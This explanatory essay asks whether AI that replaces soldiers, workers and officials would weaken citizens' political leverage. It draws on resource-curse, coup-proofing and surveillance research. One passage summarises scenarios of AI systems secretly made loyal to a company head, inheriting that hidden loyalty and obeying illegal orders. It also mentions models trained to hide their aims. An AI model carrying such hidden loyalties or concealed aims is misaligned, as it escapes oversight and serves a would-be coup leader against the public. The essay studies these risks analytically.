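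The closest precedent may be the women who did war work in Britain during the First World War. The state needed their labour, but few of them faced the dangers of the front. Their contribution was the main reason the 1918 law that gave all men the vote also gave it to some women. But the law included only women over 30 who met a property requirement, which left out many of the young women who had made shells. Those women got the vote in 1928, ten years after the government had stopped needing them in the factories.

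## What if machines replace soldiers and workers?

Conscripts and munitions workers had some influence over their governments because nobody else could fight or make the shells. AI could change that. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served people fairly well mainly because they could not function without them, and that elections are a more visible but smaller reason. As machines take over the work, people could gradually lose their influence without any AI system rebelling. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that rulers and companies that earn their money from AI will stop investing in people. Its title alludes to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have bad governments and poor citizens.

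### Taxes, fighting, policing and administration

Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, as Kulveit and colleagues note, so a government that wants revenue has good reason to keep them healthy and educated. AI could move much of that income to the owners of machines. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, cite a formula for the most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

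s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. With an invented ε of 0.5, the most a government could raise from the tax is 46% of GDP if labour earns 60% of income, but only 18% if labour earns 20%. In the second case, a government that spent 40% of GDP would have to raise more than half its money elsewhere, probably from AI companies and their customers.

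Drago and Laine apply this to schools. Parents may still want human teachers, but a state that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay those teachers. This is a forecast, and governments are still a long way from getting most of their revenue from AI companies. In 2022, taxes on companies of all kinds provided an average of only 11.5% of revenue in the OECD's mostly rich member states.

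The argument about soldiers draws on more data. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and concludes that once machines do most of the fighting, rulers will no longer need to offer the vote in return for conscription. But Ingesson and colleagues, whom he cites, linked wartime conscription only to wider voting rights, not to transitions to democracy. Britain and the United States also kept the vote after they ended conscription, although both still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

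Von Knebel concedes that drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel soon. He also thinks citizens may keep some influence over wars because their taxes pay for the fighting, but that influence would weaken if most citizens had little income to tax.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers and police limit a ruler because he cannot treat the families they come from too badly and they may refuse his orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a leader could escape both limits. In one scenario, a country threatened by a rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders. In another, the head of an AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to himself. Those systems design the next generation,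 which inherits the loyalty and eventually controls weapons.

A plotter might not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. Besides this history, the evidence for the argument includes experiments in which researchers trained AI models to hide their aims. The rest of the argument consists of scenarios about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning and weapons design. Forethought says these scenarios would require capabilities far beyond those that existed when it was writing.

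Administration is the least studied of the four. Officials can interpret a rule generously, delay an order or build up power of their own. Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to prefer AI systems that do none of these things, and warn that laws written by AI might become too complicated for citizens to use without AI's help. They base these claims on reasoning rather than measurements. A commenter under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* doubted that a ruler could avoid depending on others. The commenter argued that flattery would impair the ruler's judgement, so he would have to delegate more, and his delegates might have aims of their own.

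A ruler may stop needing people for one purpose long before he stops needing them for others. People the army no longer needs can still refuse to work. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post that calls the military part of its argument the most speculative, suggests counting how many people must cooperate before a government can use force. A similar count for taxes and administration would show where citizens still had leverage.

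### A threat that no longer helps citizens

In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, citizens win concessions because the elite needs them to fight. If machines can win the war alone, the elite loses nothing when citizens hold back, so it has no reason to offer them anything. This holds whether the enemy would take 30% of the elite's income or all of it. A larger threat will make the elite spend more on defence, but the money will go to whoever supplies the machines.

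Partial automation has a less obvious effect. Take the earlier invented example in which defeat would cost the elite 60% of its income, and suppose machines could save some of this even if the citizens did not fight. The result then depends on how much the machines can save:

- If they save nothing, the elite is frightened enough to keep paying citizens even in peacetime. It offers money and keeps power.
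- If they save a third, the elite would lose 40% of its income without the citizens. Citizens no longer believe that it will keep paying them, so it has to grant the vote.
- If they save two-thirds, it would lose 20%. Citizens believe neither promise, so they get nothing.
- If they save everything, the elite has no reason to make a promise at all.

A ruler who has automated part of his army might therefore share more power than one who has automated none of it. Nobody has tested this, and it depends on the model's assumption that war is most likely just after another war. But it shows that citizens' leverage does not necessarily fall steadily as the army automates.

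The calculation covers only foreign enemies. A ruler with an automated army may still make concessions because he fears a revolt or needs people to work.

### Twenty thousand specialists

An army may also replace most of its soldiers but still need people to maintain, adapt and direct the machines. Suppose a country of 30 million people replaces a million soldiers, each paid the average wage, with 20,000 specialists paid five times as much. Suppose too that each soldier or specialist supports three other people.

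| | Mass army | Specialist corps |
|---|---|---|
| People employed | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Pay per person, in average wages | 1 | 5 |
| Total pay, in average wages | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| People who live on this pay | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Share of the population | 13% | 0.3% |

The ruler saves 900,000 average wages a year, which he can spend on machines. If the machines cost less than that, he could pay the specialists even more. Each specialist has a much stronger bargaining position than a soldier had, because the army cannot fight without their AI skill. But the other 98% of the people the army used to employ have lost the leverage that military service gave them. AI skill can therefore be vital to a country's defence while most of its citizens become less important to the ruler.

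Teaching AI skills to everyone else would not change this if the army still needed only 20,000 people. Von Knebel makes a related point about the economy. Countries compete fiercely for AI talent, and Chinese firms have recruited engineers from Taiwan and South Korea, but this does not mean that a large share of the population must be highly educated.

Noah Smith (2025) writes in *The future of war is the future of society* that war will probably become more capital-intensive and almost certainly more knowledge-intensive. The specialist corps fits both descriptions. Smith, who says he is not a military expert, reasons that soldiers become more expensive as wages rise and societies value each life more, while machines generally cost less than people. In his view, the supply of skilled pilots limits how many drones an army can use at once, but autonomous drones will remove that limit. He goes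 too far in calling his 2013 forecast that drones would replace the infantryman "utterly vindicated", because people were still piloting the drones when he wrote this, and Russia still takes ground in Ukraine with infantry.

Smith's history of the gun also complicates the case for broad skill. A farmer with two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman who had trained all his life, so ordinary people became important in war because guns required so little skill. A commenter under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* gave a contrary example. Athens depended on skilled rowers, mostly from the middle and lower classes, to manoeuvre its warships, which may help explain why it gave such men political power. In both cases, the state needed large numbers of people. Warfare can be "knowledge-intensive" whether many people need the knowledge or only a few.

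### What oil states can tell us

Rulers of oil states already get much of their money without taxing people's work, so their behaviour is some guide to what a ruler might do with revenue from AI. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on internal security, and oil wealth can arrive without the changes in education and work that often lead people to demand democracy.

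Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that researchers making such comparisons can mistake an older difference between countries for an effect of oil. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark shows little about oil's effect. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they instead followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of the results suggested that these resources had helped democracy.

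Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect depends on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Oil wealth began to hinder transitions to democracy only after governments took control of the oil. If this is right, the parallel applies mainly to states that can collect a large share of AI profits. A government whose people merely buy AI services from foreign companies might collect very little.

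Drago and Laine suggest the intelligence curse will be taking hold when states' revenues look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But this would be a poor warning sign. By their own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Congo about a third from mining, yet Norway is a rich democracy and about three-quarters of Congo's people live in extreme poverty.

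They also quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource revenue of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Each country had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010, as the government rapidly expanded public services. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

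Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect most plots early and use drones against rebels. They may be right, but their forecast then depends on AI's power to suppress revolt as well as on the source of the government's revenue. Oman's people received hospitals and schools without gaining the power to remove their ruler, so a ruler who no longer needs his people's taxes may provide for them well and still give them no say in government.

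Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Its sovereign wealth fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti's finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. This is more encouraging for today's democracies than for people who hope to win political rights after their rulers no longer need them as soldiers or workers.

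The comparison with oil states may also be too optimistic, because they still employ human soldiers, police officers and oil workers, who can refuse to do their jobs. Late in 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's oil exports, and the Shah's regime fell the following February after the army declared itself neutral. Full automation would have removed the risk of both a strike and an army that refused to fight for him.

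### Can machines hold a country?

Taking over a mine is easier than running it among people who want it to fail. If an oil pipeline needs all 100 of its pumping stations to work, and saboteurs have a 1% chance of shutting down each one in a given month, the pipeline will run without a stoppage in only 37% of months. Robot guards that reduced the risk to 0.1% would raise this to 90%, but the ruler would have to protect every station, because losing any one of them stops the pipeline.

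Commenters under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagreed about whether robots could hold resources among hostile people and whether a victor needs to occupy a country. One participant thought that many wars no longer require occupation. He suggested that Israel would be content with an Iran that could not rebuild its air defences, whoever governed it. The critic who doubted that robots could subdue a hostile population replied that bombing can limit what a state does abroad but cannot change its politics or acquire territory.

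Both may be right about foreign wars, but a ruler always has to keep control of his own country. The critic treated a mass protest as the possible beginning of an occupation at home. The government can make concessions, use violence, or leave the protesters in control of the streets until they leave. He said governments lose such struggles 5% to 20% of the time, but gave no source.

Robots would make violence safer for the ruler, because human troops might refuse to fire on a crowd, but they would not get the survivors back to work. A ruler whose income comes from millions of people in offices, shops and workshops would still lose a great deal by terrorising them. If his income comes from automated mines and data centres, he can do without the public's cooperation, although he must still protect the power lines and water supplies that these places depend on. How much a robot army weakens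 citizens therefore depends partly on whether machines have already replaced them in the economy. This supports von Knebel's view that automating work threatens democracy more than automating armies does.

Specialists are harder to suppress than protesters because the ruler needs them to run his machines. Iran's oil workers used similar leverage to help a much larger movement. Military engineers might do the same, but a ruler could make this less likely by paying them well or recruiting people with few ties to the public. The original post notes that rulers have long drawn their enforcers from a different ethnic group for this reason. If AI could eventually maintain and improve itself, the ruler might not need the specialists either. Forethought warns that a coup leader could later replace even his closest human allies with machines.

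### Would broader AI skill restore leverage?

A person can become more useful and lose leverage at the same time. Suppose a clerk handles 50 cases a day without AI. An AI system could handle 100 alone, or 120 with the clerk. AI has more than doubled the clerk's output, but if she goes on strike, her employer now loses 20 cases a day rather than 50. Training might let her handle 130 with the system, so her employer would lose 30 in a strike. If a better model could then handle 129 alone, and the two together still handled 130, the employer would lose only one.

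Widespread AI skill therefore restores citizens' leverage only if armies and firms would get much worse results from AI without large numbers of skilled people. Otherwise, it makes citizens better workers but no harder to replace.

Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that work best with people and to keep people involved in production for as long as possible. In the longer term, they want AI systems that serve individual users, so people can share in the AI economy after their labour has lost most of its value. They also want better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, because fear of such disasters could lead governments to put AI under central control.

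Their proposal conflicts with their own forecast. They expect competition to force companies to remove people who slow AI systems down, and the same competition would push companies to drop tools that keep people involved once those people add nothing. Wider ownership would last longer, since shareholders get paid whether or not they are useful. But shareholders need courts and police to protect their property, and a ruler who did not need the shareholders could take it.

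Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the text and other output of AI models, which providers measure in tokens. At a rate of 10%, the government would collect 10 cents on a $1 bill. The money would go to the government of the country where the AI was used, so states without AI companies would benefit too. The tax could fund pensions and hospitals, but it would also make the government's revenue more like that of an oil state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state hands out the wealth that AI produces, citizens will depend more on the state, which will depend less on them.

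Forethought focuses on preventing any one person from controlling too many machines. It proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law, and auditors would check them for hidden loyalties. Such a system might refuse an order to attack parliament, as a human soldier might. Unlike a soldier, it would not demand public benefits such as better schools, so these rules could protect rights that citizens already have but would not help them bargain for new ones.

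Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. If Norway is any guide, citizens have the best chance of securing such protections while their rulers still need them.

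## Does a skilled population steady a regime or threaten it?

Even if rulers still need skilled people, they will not necessarily make the regime safer. Skilled people might support a government that treats them well, or they might use their skills to organise against it. A ruler could also pay a small technical group generously and use its work to watch everyone else. Each outcome would look different in a democracy than in an autocracy.

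| Prediction | In a democracy | In an autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people receive concessions and support the regime | Citizens value elected government and resist coups | The ruler pays well, provides good services and keeps power without free elections |
| Skilled people organise against the regime | Governments lose office more often, but elections survive unless a mass movement wants to end them | Protests grow larger, and the ruler may fall |
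| The ruler rewards a loyal technical group and watches the rest | Technology firms and security agencies gain influence, which voters and courts can limit | The regime lasts, but most people gain nothing from their skill |

An autocracy may be calm because its people are satisfied or because they are afraid. Telling which requires knowing what the ruler gave them and how much he spent on watching them.

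### Does education make countries democratic?

No country has had broad AI skill for long enough to show its political effects, so the closest evidence is about schooling. *Why does democracy need education?* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer, 2007) reports a correlation of 0.74 across 91 countries between average years of schooling in 1960 and a standard index of democracy. Schooling also seemed to come before democracy. In 65 countries, each additional year of schooling in 1960 went with a gain of 0.84 points by 2000 on a ten-point democracy score, after allowing for how democratic the country already was. Democracy in 1960 did not predict later growth in schooling.

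Some lasting feature of a country, such as the way its colonial rulers governed it, may have produced both its schools and its elections. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *From Education to Democracy?*, addressed this by comparing each country with its own past. They scored political rights in 108 countries from 0 to 1 every fifth year between 1965 and 2000. When they compared countries with one another, an extra year of schooling was associated with a score 0.027 higher five years later and about 0.09 higher in the long run. When they tested whether a country became more democratic after its adults became better educated, the estimate fell to −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. In *Income and Democracy*, the same four economists found that the link between income and democracy also disappears when each country is compared with its own past.

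Education may still have an effect, because the margin of error around −0.005 runs from about −0.042 to +0.032, which includes the original estimate of 0.027. Their two other methods gave ranges that only just exclude it, with upper ends of about 0.023 and 0.026. Glaeser and his co-authors reply that average schooling changes so slowly that a few decades of data contain little information about its effects. They cite two studies from 2006 that used a different statistical method and found an effect, even after allowing for permanent differences between countries. However, that method assumes that changes in schooling are unrelated to a country's lasting traits. This may not hold, since a country with capable officials might both build schools faster and sustain democracy more easily.

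Acemoglu and his co-authors leave open whether education changes politics over 50 or 100 years. On this evidence, a ruler has little reason to think that more schooling will drive him from office within the next decade, but a party that hopes to govern for a century has more reason to worry.

Glaeser and colleagues also offer an explanation of how schooling could threaten a dictator. In their model, a dictatorship has few supporters but can reward or punish them individually, while a democratic movement has many supporters but little hold over each of them. Schooling teaches people to cooperate and to persuade their friends to take part. Suppose that 20% of the population backs the dictator and 60% backs the democrats:

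- **With little schooling**, 40% of the dictator's supporters turn out to fight for him, but only 10% of the democrats do. The dictator has 8% of the population on the streets and the democrats have 6%.
- **With more schooling**, friends persuade each other better, and turnout rises to 64% and 25%. The dictator has 12.8% and the democrats have 15%.

The figures are invented, but the reversal depends on the model's assumption that persuasion has diminishing returns. Persuasion therefore helps a movement with low turnout more than one that already turns out most of its people.

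Education in this model makes people take part in politics without making them prefer democracy. Students helped bring down dictators in several countries, but Mussolini and Hitler also had strong student support. In a well-educated democracy, a mass movement against elections may therefore be a greater danger than a small group of plotters. There is also less evidence from the most autocratic countries that education increases participation. Glaeser and his co-authors left those countries out when they compared membership of social groups in 34 countries, because governments there force people to join organisations.

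### Will soldiers fire on people like themselves?

Protesters are in less danger if the troops sympathise with them. During Algeria's mass protests of 2019, Cebul and Grewal (2022, *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*) ran an online experiment that reminded some Algerians that their army consists largely of conscripts. The reminder made people expect less repression and say they were more willing to protest. They thought the officers might want to defend the regime but that the conscripts would identify with the crowd and resist orders to attack it.

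Cebul and Grewal also compared countries between 1945 and 2013. Conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given year, after they allowed for other likely causes. Such campaigns are rare, so the increase may be small in absolute terms. If the chance rose from 1% to 2% a year, for example, the chance of at least one campaign in ten years would rise from about 10% to 18%.

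The protesters' confidence may be misplaced. *Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) examined how soldiers responded on more than 36,000 protest-days in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. It found no evidence that conscripts were less likely to use violence, and only weak evidence that armies drawing on a larger share of the population were less violent. Regimes with conscription were also more likely to send soldiers against protesters.

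Both findings can be true, because people decide whether to protest based on what they expect soldiers to do. A false belief that conscripts will not shoot could still start a revolution or lead a crowd into a massacre. Regimes may also send troops mainly against the most threatening protests, which would make conscripts look more violent than they would be against an ordinary crowd.

Neither study measures technical skill. A drone operator in a distant control room may feel less for the people on his screen than a conscript does for the neighbours he faces, but he can more easily pretend that a camera has failed. *Disaggregating Defection*, a 2026 article on disloyalty in security forces, found that nonviolent campaigns make shirking and open criticism of the regime more likely, while desertion and changing sides are more likely in violent ones. Since technicians can shirk without anyone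 noticing, a peaceful movement might get more help from them than a ruler would expect from the number who resign.

### Why rulers waste skilled officers

A regime that wins over the public still faces danger from its own army. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) argues that autocracies that fear coups run their armies in ways that squander military power. She details these choices in her article *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016).

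| Practice | Rules for winning a war | Rules for preventing a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Competent officers rise, whatever their politics or background | Loyal officers rise, and those who win battles come under suspicion |
| Training | Units practise often and realistically, alone and together | Few units practise at once, especially near the capital, and some never fire live ammunition |
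| Command | Officers in the field make decisions within one clear chain of command | The capital makes decisions and moves officers often, so their troops do not become attached to them |
| Information | Units share what they learn with each other and with political leaders | Units may not talk freely to each other, and informers watch the officers |

A country with excellent schools can lose much of their military benefit through these rules. A talented officer may never get a command, and a crew that could learn to work with artillery may not meet the gunners until the battle. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, Saddam Hussein sometimes limited training because he feared that sending soldiers abroad to learn to use foreign weapons would weaken their Iraqi nationalism.

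James Quinlivan, who studied coup-proofing in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, had earlier argued that regimes that guard against coups would encourage technical expertise, because expert officers would understand how risky a coup is. But Talmadge thinks expertise makes officers more dangerous. Quinlivan's argument may hold for a radar technician who commands nobody, but it is less convincing for a popular general.

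A ruler may put preventing a coup first even when he faces a strong foreign enemy, because a coup can remove him in a day, while wars and insurgencies usually leave him time to correct his mistakes. Powell (2017) cites several studies that found coup-proofing lowers the risk of a coup, and others that found it substantially weakens the army.

Some rulers do shift from preventing coups towards winning wars when a foreign enemy becomes the greater danger to their survival. From 1937 to 1941, Stalin ran his army in ways meant to prevent coups, but he moved towards practices suited to winning wars as Nazi Germany threatened to destroy his regime. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) describes a similar change in Iraq. In the later years of its war with Iran, Saddam changed his policies on promotion, training, command and information, and his army improved. After the war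 he needed skilled officers less, and they lost the freedom they had gained. The army became ineffective again, as its defeats in 1991 and 2003 showed.

The change may also come too late. Iran's revolutionary rulers worried mainly about coups and then about rebels at home, and Thaler (2023) argues that they survived Iraq's invasion only because the Iraqi forces hesitated. They eventually corrected the mistake. Nicaragua's revolutionaries made the opposite mistake, preparing for foreign enemies while insurgencies grew at home, and they corrected it too.

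This choice is harder for some autocracies than for others. Talmadge expects personal and military dictatorships to fear coups most, because they lack strong institutions or came to power by force themselves. A well-organised ruling party can face as little danger from its army as a stable democracy does. She cites China's campaigns in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 as wars in which a communist state seems to have used effective practices. If she is right, some one-party states could make good use of broad AI skill, while many personal dictatorships with equally able citizens could not.

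Coup-proofing can also make an army less reliable against a popular uprising. Neu (2018) found that armies are more likely to defect when a dictator has damaged their ability to do their job. Peace Science Digest reports research in which forces divided to prevent coups defected more often, while those divided for real specialisation defected less often. This suggests that a separate cyber or drone service is safer for the ruler if it exists to do specialised work than if it exists to spy on the army.

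But a professional army may bring a different danger, nonviolent resistance. *The military before the march* (2024) argues that such resistance is more likely in autocracies whose political leaders have struck a bargain with a cohesive military. A ruler who keeps his officers united and satisfied could therefore face fewer desertions but more protests.

### Could AI command tools ease the choice?

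AI might let a ruler keep central control of the army while losing less military effectiveness. Suppose an enemy vehicle stops for ten minutes, and a crew needs permission from three headquarters in turn before it can attack. If each headquarters takes five minutes, permission arrives five minutes too late. If AI sorts the reports and each decision takes two minutes, the crew can attack after six. But a crew with no authority of its own still couldn't attack once jamming cut its link to headquarters.

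Simulators could let drone crews practise without moving armed units near the capital. But the skill they gain would still be dangerous to the ruler, because a crew that can hit a moving armoured vehicle at the front could also hit a president's car.

Sharing information poses a similar problem for a ruler. A shared digital map like Ukraine's Delta helps neighbouring units work together, but it could also show plotters which loyal units stood between them and the palace. The ruler could limit what each officer sees and have software search their messages for signs of conspiracy, but he would then depend on the engineers who ran the system, and they could plot against him too.

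Software that looks for disloyalty may also lead the ruler to waste more talent. Imagine that 20 of an army's 10,000 officers are plotting, and the software catches 90% of plotters but wrongly flags 2% of loyal officers. It would flag 18 plotters and about 200 loyal officers. If the ruler dismissed everyone it flagged, more than 90% of the officers he lost would be loyal. He could investigate them first, but a ruler who believes he has only days to stop a coup may not wait.

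These tools are therefore most useful for speeding up decisions and least useful for promotion, because the ruler does not want capable people in command. A system that accurately ranked officers by ability would help him win a war, but he could also use the ranking to decide whom to remove.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps an autocracy control its people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, public security bodies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI. One contract with a police department in Heilongjiang province was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

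Local police bought more of this technology in the three months after unrest, and the increase was much larger than any rise just before it. Something else might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers also ran the analysis counting only the unrest that local weather would predict. Weather affects whether people protest, but police purchases cannot change the weather. The results were similar.

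Researchers tested whether facial-recognition AI helped police curb unrest by looking at what happened in weather that usually encourages it. Such weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already acquired more of the technology. AI bought by institutions such as hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because those places were richer or more modern.

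The police bought other things at the same time, including more high-resolution cameras, so the effect may come from all the purchases together. News records may also miss unrest if police with better surveillance are better at keeping it out of the press. Beraja and his co-authors answer that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and that other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, give very similar counts. However, their average of 2.4 events per prefecture in each quarter implies nearly 20,000 events over their 8,167 observations, about twice the total they report. Some events may be counted in more than one prefecture.

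The study also offers evidence about which skilled people an autocrat needs. Police agencies that bought more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer officers and shifted towards higher-skilled desk jobs. Two years after a company won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Many of these were for ordinary commercial customers. The company was also three times as likely to begin exporting.

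Only 1,095 of the 7,837 facial-recognition companies, or 14%, won a public security contract, and those companies averaged almost 26 contracts each. This pattern is close to the prediction that a ruler rewards a loyal technical group and watches the rest. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the government's continuing need for the technology may make its promise not to seize these companies' property more believable. Models of the vote involve a similar problem of broken promises, but here the benefit goes to a few firms.

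The researchers point out that their results do not mean AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Unrest may also fall because officials deal with complaints. But the findings weaken the idea that a more capable public must become harder to govern, because the government's ability to watch people may grow with their ability to organise. In a follow-up paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import such technology from China, particularly in years of unrest. A ruler can therefore buy much of this technology without first educating the population.

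### What happens when an autocracy teaches AI to everyone?

China and the United Arab Emirates have been expanding AI lessons in schools since 2025. Nobody will be able to measure the political effects for some time, because a child who was six in 2025 will turn 18 in 2037.

Glaeser and his co-authors argue that what pupils are taught matters less than whether they learn to work together and persuade one another. By that reasoning, a class that builds a robot as a team would do more to help pupils organise protests later than one in which each child follows instructions on a screen. Glaeser's group also doubts that indoctrination can cancel the effect, because people who had been through years of communist teaching led the peaceful revolutions in Eastern Europe. But Acemoglu and his co-authors note that education levels in some communist countries were already high in the 1980s and did not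 rise markedly just before the regimes fell. Education may have helped people organise once the regimes weakened, but it cannot explain why the regimes weakened when they did.

Glaeser and his co-authors suggest that the Tiananmen protest of 1989 failed partly because the students got little support in a country where most people had little education. China's people have far more schooling now, so by the same reasoning a student protest could spread further. But the police also have far better surveillance, which the model does not account for.

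AI lessons, unlike arithmetic lessons, may make people more aware of censorship. Armies and firms need people who notice when a model's answer is wrong or incomplete, and a pupil who learns to do this may also notice that a Chinese chatbot will not discuss what happened in Tiananmen Square. The government could teach people to check technical answers but punish them for checking political ones, and many would probably learn to keep the two apart, as Soviet engineers did. Open-weight models that run on home computers would make such punishment harder to enforce.

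A ruler can give all children enough AI skill to use approved tools, and reserve advanced training and powerful computers for people he trusts. The economy would gain from wide use of AI, while most citizens would remain easy to replace.

### The programmers who left Russia

Skilled people who cannot vote a government out and are afraid to protest may still be able to leave. Russia's technical workers began leaving in large numbers after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within days the government offered IT workers deferment from conscription and cheaper mortgages, and exempted IT companies from profit tax. When it mobilised reservists that September, it spared many IT specialists with degrees.

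In December Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly 10% of the workforce of IT companies, were abroad, but that 80% of those who had left still worked for Russian firms. If so, the companies had lost only about 2% of their workforce. When some lawmakers wanted to restrict remote work from abroad, his ministry opposed this because a ban could have pushed the emigrants into jobs with foreign competitors.

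This is fairly good evidence of citizen leverage. The government treated programmers better than most other people because they were hard to replace and could find work elsewhere. It gave them money and safety from the draft, but no greater say in how the country is governed. The benefits also went to one profession, while men with less useful skills had to fight in their place.

Shadayev's figures may be too low, since he had reason to play down the loss, and they cover only one industry. Returns are even harder to count. Russian officials have since said that many people came back, but someone who crosses the border several times can appear in the statistics as several departures and returns. A programmer may also return because his visa or savings ran out, rather than because the government won him over.

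Emigration can make an autocracy more stable. Suppose 300 of a city's 1,000 engineers oppose the government. If 100 engineers leave and 80 of them are opponents, the city loses 10% of its engineers but 27% of the opponents among them. Those who remain are on average more loyal or more cautious, and potential protest leaders are now abroad. The country also loses skill, but this hurts the ruler only if the army or the economy runs short of it. Russia's loss of skilled people did not stop its drone production from growing enormously in the following years.
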